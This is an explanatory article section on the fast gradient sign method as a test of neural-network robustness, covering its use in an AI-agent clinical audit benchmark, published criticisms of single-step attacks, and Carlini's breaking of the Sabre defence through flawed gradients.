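FGSM is the main gradient-based test in Eniolade (2026), *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*. An AI agent receives a medical prediction model, patient data and a written specification, and must audit the model's security. The data concern breast cancer diagnosis and deaths in intensive care. The agent trains a substitute model to approximate the original model's gradients, alters the patient records with FGSM and measures the original model's performance on the altered records. FGSM robustness is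 one of four parts of the final score, alongside calibration, resistance to a privacy attack and resistance to a gradient-free attack.

The audit uses AUROC instead of the usual FGSM accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Eniolade chose FGSM partly because it takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass. The most heavily defended models in the task were trained on FGSM examples, so this part of the audit tests them with the same kind of attack they trained on. Carlini and colleagues warn that this is likely to overestimate robustness. The problem matters less here than it would for a hospital that relied on the score, because the task's main purpose is to see whether agents can carry out an audit correctly.

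*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025), a doctoral thesis on networks that estimate their own uncertainty, uses FGSM on MNIST with budgets up to 0.05. It proposes a network that assigns belief to sets of labels as well as single labels, and compares its confidence on attacked digits with a conventional network's. These attacks are mild, since Hummel and colleagues' undefended network still classified 95% of digits correctly under FGSM at 0.05. They can show whether confidence falls as images change, but they can't rule out other perturbations that make the network confidently wrong.

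It is hard to say how many papers use FGSM and nothing stronger. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that most papers relied solely on PGD or weaker versions of it such as FGSM, and Eniolade calls FGSM the most widely used evaluation method in the literature, but neither gives a count.

### Advice against it, and uses that remain

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues advised against using FGSM to evaluate robustness because of label leaking, and recommended one-step attacks that don't use the true label. This solves only part of the problem, since their ImageNet network resisted such an attack but failed against its iterative version.

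Carlini and colleagues accept FGSM as one part of an evaluation but object to relying on a single-step attack alone. They point out that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM to demonstrate that networks behave almost linearly, and never meant it as a strong test. Many defences resist it almost perfectly, some of them only because they mask gradients.

Within those limits, FGSM is useful for screening. If FGSM makes the model misclassify an input, that input already counts as an error in worst-case accuracy, so the evaluator doesn't need to attack it again. At ε = 0.20, FGSM left only 28% of Hummel and colleagues' test digits correctly classified. If a PGD test would otherwise compute 500 gradients for every digit, running FGSM first would cut the computation by about 70%.

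FGSM also suits teaching. Hummel and colleagues chose it for a study meant to be accessible to students because it is easy to interpret and needs little computation. In their main example, the network recognised a 7 with 99.9% confidence, but after one step with ε = 0.15 it classified the image as a 1 with 71% confidence. They also ran PGD, so readers can see how much the single step misses.

### The Sabre case

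FGSM accuracy can also reveal a broken evaluation. An iterative attack should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM's single step, and Carlini and colleagues advise checking that it does. If it doesn't, the iterative attack is probably faulty, and they suggest plotting the loss after each step and trying a smaller step size.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, describes a defence that failed this check. Sabre processes each input before passing it to an adversarially trained network, and a leading security conference accepted the paper in 2024. In the published results, accuracy was higher under PGD with 100 steps than under FGSM. The figures for Speech Commands, a set of recorded words, were also higher with an attack than without one:

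| Attack | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.57% |
| FGSM | 91.21% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 95.40% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 95.68% |

The cause was one line of code that replaced the gradient of Sabre's processing step with a crude approximation, although the true gradient was available and much more useful. When Carlini removed the approximation, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at ε = 8/255. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it fell below 5%, and to 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of seven.

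Sabre's developers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each with a small change to the code. The second version rounded the inputs with a function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. Against the fourth version, PGD raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps and accuracy fell to 4%.

The third version resembles the classifier with scaled scores. It rounded its inputs to eight levels, so the gradient was zero, PGD made no progress, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 appeared to be 90%. Carlini skipped the rounding while searching for perturbations and restored it for the final classification, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Comparing PGD with FGSM wouldn't have exposed this fault, because neither attack has a direction to follow when the gradient is zero. An attack that doesn't use gradients might have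 exposed it, but the original evaluation of Sabre didn't include one.
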